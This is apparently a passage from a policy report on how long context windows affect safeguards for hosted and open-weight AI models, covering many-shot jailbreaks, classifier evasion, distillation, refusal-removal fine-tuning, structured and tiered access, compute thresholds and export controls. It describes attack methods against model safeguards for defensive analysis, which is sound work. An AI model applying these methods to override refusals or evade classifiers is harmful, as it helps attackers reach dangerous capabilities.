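After 20 attempts, that comes to about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once may keep failing, but repeated attempts clearly help.

In Anthropic's tests of the older classifiers, about one in every 53,000 attempts revealed a high-risk vulnerability. A customer who sent even a small fraction of that many requests about nerve agents would give the provider good reason to close the account. The provider can also study the attempts and update its classifiers for all customers.

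An attacker can get around some account checks by opening new accounts or buying access through someone else, so these checks are only as effective as the provider's ability to link related accounts.

### The routes that attackers take

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An attacker who uses an open model avoids all the provider's safeguards. Resold access leaves the classifiers in place but weakens the account checks, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the person behind the request.

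Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that older open models such as DeepSeek were good enough for many attackers. Their safeguards were easy to overcome, and an attacker whose request was refused could start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

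These attackers had little need for the strongest closed models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It is therefore unclear whether attackers choose open models because the safeguards on closed ones work or because open models are cheap and adequate. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon and needed the most capable model might choose differently.

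Attackers also misuse hosted models directly. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Oversight of the service let Anthropic ban the accounts as it identified them, over about ten days, but too late to prevent those break-ins.

Such cases can't show how common each route is. Providers choose which incidents to publish, and they can report only the misuse they notice. Private use of an open model leaves no record with any provider, so it is discovered only if an investigator finds traces of it. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on how often criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited. The evidence also covers different types of harm, since the NCSC's is about hacking and Anthropic's published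 classifier tests are about CBRN weapons. A lack of reported weapons cases could mean that the classifiers work, that few people have tried, or that nobody has caught those who succeeded.

### Copying a model through its API

API access can also help someone produce weights of their own. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The developer doesn't obtain the original weights, but it fully controls a model that has learned some of the same abilities.

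OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious in any single account. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. They also don't measure how much of Claude's ability the other models gained.

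Distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even if the closed model never answers a dangerous question. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* tested this by asking protected models harmless questions on related subjects and fine-tuning open models on the answers. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Since each request and answer was harmless, a classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have had little basis for blocking any of them.

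Training a copy on a model's answers doesn't depend on long-context learning, because short, ordinary prompts are enough. Unlike an override through the context, it also leaves the attacker with answers and a trained model that the provider can't take back. If the provider discovers the copying, it can close the accounts and stop further collection.

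## What the evidence means for structured access

Structured access means offering a model through an interface that limits who may use it and how, instead of publishing the model. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the case for this policy when a prompt could hold only a few thousand tokens. Long contexts weaken the part of the case that depends on users being unable to change how the model behaves. The rest depends on the provider running the model on its own servers, which no prompt can change.

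### What Shevlane's case depends on

Shevlane separates use controls from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use a model, for what, and how much. They include monitoring, rate limits, different levels of access for different users, and the power to revoke it. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model. They protect the use controls, because a user who could alter the model could also remove the limits on its use.

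Shevlane writes that users of a cloud service "cannot directly modify the model". They still can't change the weights, but an attacker only needs to change the model's behaviour, and in-context learning can do that without changing the weights. Shevlane discusses worked examples in prompts as a way to narrow what a model does, but many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism to widen what it does.

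Providers can no longer assume that restrictions trained into a model are safe from API customers. Monitoring, rate limits and revocation don't depend on that assumption, because a customer who overrides a refusal still sends every request through the provider's servers and can still lose the account. Distillation is a more serious problem for controls meant to stop customers from reproducing the model, but it doesn't require long prompts.

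Long contexts remove much of the protection Shevlane described for structured access if a company puts a refusal-trained model behind an API and does little else, but much less if the company also screens the output, keeps records and acts on them.

### How long contexts affect each part of the gap

Long contexts have narrowed the gap most clearly for override, although newer models resist long lists of examples much better than Claude 2.0 did. A company that hosts its model can also add a defence such as SafeEnd for every customer at once.

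How much long context helps an API customer depends on why the model lacks an answer. If the developer filtered the material out of the training data, the customer can put documents in the context and recover some of what is missing. Where training has only suppressed the knowledge, fine-tuning has recovered far more of it than any prompt researchers have tried, so the gap between API access and weight access remains wide.

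A long context can't switch off external safeguards, but it may make them less accurate, as happened with the open classifiers in the LongGuard tests. A company could recover much of the lost accuracy by checking long inputs in pieces.

Long contexts do little to reduce oversight, and hundreds of invented exchanges may even make an attack easier to notice, provided someone reviews the prompts. Anthropic still requires 30 days of data retention for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

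Reusing a long prompt now costs much less than people expected in early discussions of long contexts, because providers store processed prompts and charge less when customers use them again. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, but $0.25 per million for cached tokens. Without caching, a customer who asked a hundred questions with a 70,000-token attack prompt would pay about $70. With caching, the first request costs $0.70 and the other 99 cost about $1.73, for a total of $2.43. These figures exclude the questions, the answers and any surcharge for storing the prompt.

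That is close to the $2.50 in computing costs that *Badllama 3* reported for removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B. The API customer would also be using a far more capable model and wouldn't need to rent hardware. But this assumes the customer has a prompt that works on Fable 5.1, and no published test has found one. For a well-defended service, the main cost is the expert time needed to find an attack.

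### When both kinds of access become riskier

People who have a model's weights can use long contexts too. They can fine-tune a private copy until it stops refusing and then fill its context with technical documents. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, that combination defeated every defence.

The measure that Dombrowski and colleagues used, accuracy multiplied by compliance, helps to show what this does to the gap. It needs one more factor for an API, the share of harmful answers that get past the provider's filters:

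$$\text{usable ability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance} \times \text{pass rate}$$

The pass rate for a private copy is 1. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that the model answers 80% of questions correctly without documents and 90% with them, and that it complies with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% after fine-tuning.

| Situation | API | Weights | Difference |
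|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, no filter | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Documents in the context, no filter | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Documents, and the context raises API compliance to 50% | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Documents, and the context raises API compliance to 95% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| As in the row above, with a filter that stops 90% of harmful answers | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Adding documents to the context, by itself, widens the security gap between API access and weight access, because the extra knowledge helps more when an attacker has a copy of the model that always complies. The gap shrinks only if the context also overrides refusals, and even then a good filter restores most of it. The figures for API access are too low for a patient attacker, who can repeat a blocked request. The figures for weight access leave out the extra memory that long contexts need on a private machine.

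The argument that long contexts help both groups is therefore correct but only partly reassuring. With the filter in place, weight access keeps its full advantage over the API, but API customers get about twice as much usable help as they do with short prompts. An API can be safer than published weights without being safe enough, and Tse and colleagues' case for giving proprietary models higher risk thresholds depends on it being both.

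### The argument over open weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting the distribution of weights would leave the real weakness in place, which is that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from any model that customers can fine-tune. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as to Llama 2. Restrictions would also push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and other unmonitored channels, and make countries without their own computing infrastructure more dependent on foreign companies.

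The results on long contexts seem to strengthen this argument, since they show that some closed models' safeguards fail without any fine-tuning. But the same failure has different consequences under API access and weight access. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could inspect the training data and delete the resulting model. Meta could do nothing comparable about Llama 2, because releasing weights removes every external safeguard and nobody can reverse the release.

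Gomes accepts that the benefits and risks of open weights are inseparable, and proposes building controls into AI chips instead. One suggested rule would have chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. This rule would probably miss the attacks at issue here, because removing refusals takes very little computation and a jailbreak through the context involves no training.

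Technology companies took up the same dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, compares open models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed the letter.

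Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement three days later, it called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever advocating a ban. It argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But it rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for instance, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence takes years. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

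Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from stricter treatment of open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a concern, shared by Trump administration adviser David Sacks, that such treatment could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Testing both kinds of model would partly answer that concern. It would also fit the evidence better than a rule based only on how a company releases its model, because some hosted services barely slow an expert down.

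In June, a US export-control order restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by nationality. According to The Next Web, the company found the rule impractical to enforce on a shared cloud service and switched both models off worldwide. It restored them on 1 July. No developer could have withdrawn published weights in this way. But Anthropic could cut off some customers only by cutting off all of them, and it said that other companies' models offered the restricted capability anyway.

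### Staged and tiered release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer could begin with API access for a limited group, widen it to monitored public use, add fine-tuning on its own servers, and eventually publish the weights. It would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported doing so, and might never reach the last. Thinking Machines places a fine-tuning API between ordinary API access and open weights, because it allows worse misuse than an ordinary API but still lets the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a fine-tuning API, Tinker, but the fine-tuning experiments also support it.

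Long contexts make the API stage more informative. If attackers can already change a model's behaviour through the prompt, monitored use will reveal some of what they would do with more control. It will reveal less about what they could do by retraining the model, so that risk needs a separate test.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model's openness be proportionate to its demonstrated safety. For a risky model with clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox without handling the weights. The sandbox preserves more of the security gap, because a credentialed researcher's copy of the weights could leak.

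Toh and Jain go further and classify users. In their scheme, anyone may use or download the simplest models anonymously, while researchers and businesses register for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations may use frontier models, with full records of who did what. Regulators would assign each system to a tier according to its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide the tier.

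None of those criteria covers how much of the context a user controls. Two services could offer the same model for the same purpose and end up in the same tier, even if one accepts a million tokens of invented conversation and the other accepts only short typed messages. Toh and Jain would already ask whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. Regulators could also ask whether those safeguards survive the longest prompt the service accepts.

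### Who may write the conversation history

API customers can invent the model's earlier replies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini copied bad advice far more often when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to follow than when the prompt presented it as evidence. A provider could therefore let customers supply any text but control what the model treats as its own past behaviour.

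Anthropic has already built part of what this would require. Its newer models produce encrypted records of their reasoning, called thinking blocks, which customers send back with each request. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are unchanged. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. It is meant to prevent distillation, because an attacker who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

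The check does not stop many-shot attacks, because Anthropic still lets customers write the model's earlier replies themselves, and an invented conversation without thinking blocks contains nothing for the API to verify. If a customer alters a real conversation, the developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, describes a setting that drops the affected blocks and lets the request through.

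A provider could extend the idea by signing every genuine reply and presenting unsigned ones to the model as quoted material. Banning unsigned replies completely would be too strict, because businesses use them to demonstrate a style, and a conversation moved from another provider will contain replies from that provider's model. As a compromise, the provider could accept a few unsigned replies from anyone but a long series only from verified customers. Anil and colleagues' attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples, although the right limit would differ between models.

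An attacker could get around this rule by typing the whole invented dialogue into a single message, but that weaker version of the attack mostly failed in Ackerman and Panickssery's longest tests. So the rule would probably help, but the provider would still need to train the model against long prompts and screen its output.

### Who gets the longest contexts

Providers have been removing limits on long contexts. In August 2025, Anthropic offered its million-token window only to customers who had bought at least $400 of API credit (Willison, 2025). The company dropped this restriction in March 2026. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, with no reduction in rate limits. By October, Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work, had a million-token window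 too.

The old restriction was a weak safeguard, because $400 is not much to a serious attacker and spending it doesn't verify their identity. The evidence doesn't clearly justify bringing back a general limit. Most long prompts contain ordinary documents or code, and adding examples had little effect on the newer models that researchers have tested. A provider could instead apply stricter checks when a very long prompt also contains many unsigned replies or touches on a dangerous subject. It would first need to test how its own model behaves near the maximum context length, since refusals weakened again there in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

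### How to screen memory and cached prompts

Customers no longer have to send all the text a model reads. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced memory stores, which carry information between an agent's sessions. A later feature reorganises these stores using transcripts of past sessions. Since November, Anthropic's API has also been able to keep a conversation on the server, so each request contains only the new messages.

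If a classifier checked only the newest message, an attacker could store the examples or documents first and ask the dangerous question later. The provider therefore needs to screen the whole context that reaches the model, wherever the text came from. It could save the classifier's result with a cached prompt to avoid repeating the same check. But that result would cover only the stored text, so the provider would still have to screen each new question and answer together with that text. It would also have to recheck the stored text whenever it updated the classifier.

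Summaries raise a similar problem. Anthropic's API can now replace a long conversation with a signed summary, and the signature should prevent a customer from forging one. But it can't guarantee that the original conversation was harmless, so a summary of a successful attack could preserve the attack's effect in fewer tokens. Anthropic's release notes do not describe how the company screens summaries, memory stores or cached prompts. According to the notes, a conversation held on the server expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

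### When to check identity

Anthropic's restricted releases of 2026 show one way to apply identity checks. In April, it offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity work. By November, organisations that had passed one of the company's verification programmes could use Mythos 5.2, while the public could use Fable 5.2, which had the same capabilities. Anthropic doesn't explain in the release notes how the two differ, but verified organisations presumably face fewer restrictions on security work. Claude Fable 5, the first public model in that line, runs safety classifiers on requests and answers.

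Toh and Jain would be stricter and give frontier capability only to vetted organisations. Anthropic in effect uses classifiers instead of vetting for most customers. That is reasonable where the classifiers are strong, as they appear to be for weapons, but harder to defend for harms they don't cover. An intermediate rule would require customers to identify themselves before using features that make an attack easier, such as long invented histories or fine-tuning, and leave everything else open.

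Checking the account holder is of limited use if someone else is sending the requests. In October, Anthropic began letting businesses that resell access, or build products on it, identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then ban one customer without cutting off the whole business. This helps with honest resellers, but the illegal ones that the NCSC warned about have no reason to take part.

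### Testing worst-case contexts before release

Developers have begun to test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals. Before publishing the weights of its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Casper and colleagues found that only OpenAI had reported such tests for a frontier open model, which may still be true because neither Inkling model was at the frontier.

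The developer of a closed model should run this test too, because a helpful-only version can usually do at least as much as a jailbroken one. The main exception is knowledge supplied in the prompt, so the developer should also give the helpful-only version relevant documents, up to the full length of its context window.

A second test should measure how easily a customer could reach that level through the released service, with every filter switched on. Testers would need the same access as the least restricted customer, including the ability to invent conversation histories, use stored memory and send the longest prompts. The developer would have to repeat the test after lengthening the context window or adding a memory feature, even if the weights stayed the same. Thinking Machines describes its fine-tuning study and the work of four outside testing organisations, but mentions no tests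 with long contexts.

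## What the evidence means for rules based on computing power

A law that makes developers test their models has to define which models it covers. The EU and California do this partly by counting the computation used in training. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals and overriding them with a long prompt both take far too little computation to affect this count, so long contexts don't open a new loophole for people who want to remove safeguards. The problem for these rules is that a model can gain abilities after the counting stops, including through long contexts.

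### Why regulators count training computation

Regulators would ideally measure how dangerous a model is, but that takes expert testing and is possible only once the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training computation is the best available substitute for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. With a given training method, they can't reduce it much without making the model worse. It also rises with cost, so a threshold based on it spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computation for a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) and $70 million for 10^26.

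Training computation is linked to risk indirectly. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call training computation a very crude proxy for risk.

Governments also have a practical reason to focus on computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can detect, count and restrict access to them. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

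### The rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Recital 111 of the Act, the training total includes pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning, if they happen before deployment.

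A company that modifies someone else's model can take on duties of its own. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

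California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line at 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the line must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. (A federal reporting rule used the same figure of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.)

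### The computation needed to remove safeguards

For example, a dense model with 70 billion weights uses all of them for every token. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the training algorithm must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes this model on 51 harmful examples, the number that Dombrowski and colleagues used, and each has 500 tokens. Three passes over the data process 76,500 tokens:

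$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times 76{,}500 \approx 3.2\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A second attacker uses a 70,000-token prompt, about the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. Reading it once takes

$$2 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times 70{,}000 \approx 1.0\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Four readings without caching therefore take more computation than the fine-tuning. This estimate leaves out attention, whose computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, attention would add about 6×10^15 FLOP per reading, so two readings would match the fine-tuning.

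The table compares both attacks with the legal thresholds. Its figure for the computing power used in the original training is based on an assumed 15 trillion tokens of data, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.

| Activity or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Reading the 70,000-token prompt once, without attention | 1.0×10^16 |
| Fine-tuning on 51 examples | 3.2×10^16 |
| EU test for a modified model (a third of the original training) | 2.1×10^24 |
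| Original training | 6.3×10^24 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10^26 |

The EU's presumption begins at about 300 million times the computation used in the fine-tuning attack and a billion times that used in one reading. The threshold for modified models is lower, but the attacker would still have to repeat the fine-tuning 65 million times to reach it. California counts later fine-tuning toward its 10^26 threshold, but that makes no difference here because this attack would add only about one three-billionth of that amount.

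Compute thresholds have never detected the removal of safeguards, whether through an API or through access to the weights. They were designed to identify developers of powerful models, and stripping a model's refusals doesn't make it more powerful.

A more ambitious attacker might come closer to the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a third of 10^25 FLOP costs about $2.3 million. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions. Such an attacker might use enough computation to count as the provider of a new model. But a new provider's duties are to evaluate and report, and someone training a model to help build a weapon is unlikely to notify the Commission.

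### Ability gained after training

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the computation used in pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between computation and performance are based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more computation, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation, according to studies they cite, including one by Davidson and colleagues from 2023.

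Davidson and colleagues measured an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have raised performance by the same amount. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then improves it in a way that hardly changes the official count of training computation. A 5-fold gain would make it perform like a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, and a 20-fold gain like one trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

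Newer evidence suggests that this gap has become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial training runs still help. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But on the index of overall ability in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, the original GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may distort the prediction figures, but the conclusion would change only if that distortion concealed a large improvement.

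Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the timing doesn't prove that either caused it.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and California's law counts that computation. The models also use extra computation each time they answer, which neither law counts. Both improve a model such as o3, so its score doesn't show how much of the gain came from uncounted computation.

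Rules based on training compute mostly don't cover the gains from long contexts. A customer can make a model more useful without any training by adding technical documents or better instructions to a prompt. GEPA's automated prompt rewriting, for example, improved GPT-4.1 Mini this way. In the *EdgeBench* experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on long tasks with a larger context window. Developers do some extra training to make long windows work, but the gains from what customers later put in them come at inference.

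In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a shift towards computation at inference could derail governance based on thresholds for training computation. Ord also expected the shift to make open weights less important, since someone who downloads a model still has to pay for the computation it needs to perform at its best. This cost would favour access through an API, where the provider owns the hardware, but it gives less protection against an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

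Regulators can't close the gap by adding the computation used to run a model to the computation used to train it. The total would mostly reflect the model's popularity, since a billion short, harmless conversations use a lot of computation without making the model more capable. The computation used for a single answer is a better guide to ability, but a customer could get around a limit on it by dividing a task into many requests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats extra inference as one of several techniques that could let a capable model stay below a threshold, along with fine-tuning and building on an existing model.

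DeepSeek's models show that training computation can be a poor guide to ability. According to the company's published figures, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which anyone can download and which scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, well above the original GPT-4. R1 is also below the threshold unless the reinforcement learning took twice as much computation as the pre-training.

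### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to such cases by arguing that a threshold should only select models for closer examination. They compare it with the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users a month. The user count is a quick way to find platforms worth examining, though a platform that size isn't necessarily harmful. For AI, they argue that the subsequent evaluation should determine which safeguards a developer needs, and that evaluators should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out everything the model can do.

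This is a good answer for the strongest closed models. An API's protection matters most for these models, and if their developers have to evaluate them anyway, the evaluation can include long contexts. A regulator could then consider what a model does with a million-token prompt, and wouldn't need to convert the prompt into an equivalent number of training operations.

The answer works less well for models below the threshold, because nobody is required to examine them. Regulators could lower the threshold to allow for later gains. If these gains are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, a threshold meant to catch the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model would have to be set between 5×10^23 and 2×10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, such training runs cost between $350,000 and $1.4 million, so the rule would apply to many small companies and university groups whose models pose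 little risk.

The AI Act has a more precise mechanism, which lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII include how many tasks a model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new tasks and what tools it can use. The first two come close to describing in-context learning. But the Commission has to notice the model and make a case for designating it, whereas the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP applies automatically.

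A filter based on training can also miss changes made after release, because a provider can lengthen a model's context window or add stored memory months later with little or no further training. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a new report if the result is a "substantially modified version" of the model, but it is unclear whether a longer window would qualify. Regulators could settle this by listing the changes to a service that require a new evaluation, regardless of how much computation they use.

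### What cloud providers can check

Most developers who don't own a data centre rent one, so cloud companies can check who is training large models. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of counting computation. A cloud company can verify how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model, its training data or other trade secrets.

Such checks suit large training runs. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 weeks of chip time, or 4,000 chips for three months. In practice, chips run well below full speed during training, so they need even more time. A cloud company can hardly overlook an order of that size, and it can ask for proof of identity before accepting it.

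The fine-tuning attack in the example above would take less than two minutes on one A100 at full speed. In practice it would take longer, and a model this large needs compression to fit on a single chip, but the job would still look like thousands of others. The cloud company could recognise it only by inspecting the customer's data, which would remove the confidentiality that made the check attractive. An attacker could also use privately owned hardware.

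Cloud checks don't detect an attack through the context either, because an API customer doesn't rent chips. The model's provider can see the attack because it sees the text itself. Requiring API providers to identify customers who use the riskiest features, much as in the tiered access schemes discussed earlier, would therefore do more to address long-context misuse than a rule for cloud companies.

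Cloud companies could still help monitor the use of open models that are too large for most people to run at home. Someone running one with its refusals removed and its context full of documents may need to rent several high-end chips for the length of the project. The order would be too small to stand out, but an identity check would at least leave a record for investigators.

### Export controls on chips, weights and access

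The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls affect inference as well as training, because long contexts and long chains of reasoning need a lot of memory and computation. They can limit how many copies of a powerful model a rival state can run, but they do little to stop a small group that needs one copy for a few days.

Controls on weights are harder to apply. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export rules for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but left out models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right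 chokepoints.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and in effect treated API access as an export, although API customers never receive the weights. As Khawam describes it, the department's order required Anthropic to have a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

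The evidence on long contexts doesn't support treating API access and weight access alike, because a long prompt doesn't give customers everything that weights do. A foreign customer of Fable 5 could not keep the model after losing the account, retrain it in private or switch off its classifiers. The argument for controlling API access is stronger when the ability itself is the concern, because a customer who can get help with an attack from the model as released doesn't need to override anything. Customers can also train another model on its answers. Rules could address these risks by requiring stronger customer checks for the most dangerous abilities and keeping the strictest licences for transfers of weights, which nobody can reverse.

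### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes closer to ability than computation does. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, also called pre-training loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

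where $n$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about one half on (geometric) average.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at values of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Pachocki suggests limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). These limits would be much stricter than the existing thresholds, which let a developer continue as long as it meets certain duties. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the broader case for limiting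 how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects more efficient training methods, which improve a model's predictions without increasing computation. This may matter a great deal now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI's models would pass through the range that concerns Pachocki in less than seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate, which leaves little time to agree on a limit. However, the test data are limited and come from OpenAI's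 own code, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different abilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives further scores from Anthropic's internal index. The table lists them beside Epoch AI's.

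| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 | 128.3 (May 2024 version) |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 | 146.8 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models don't overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference.

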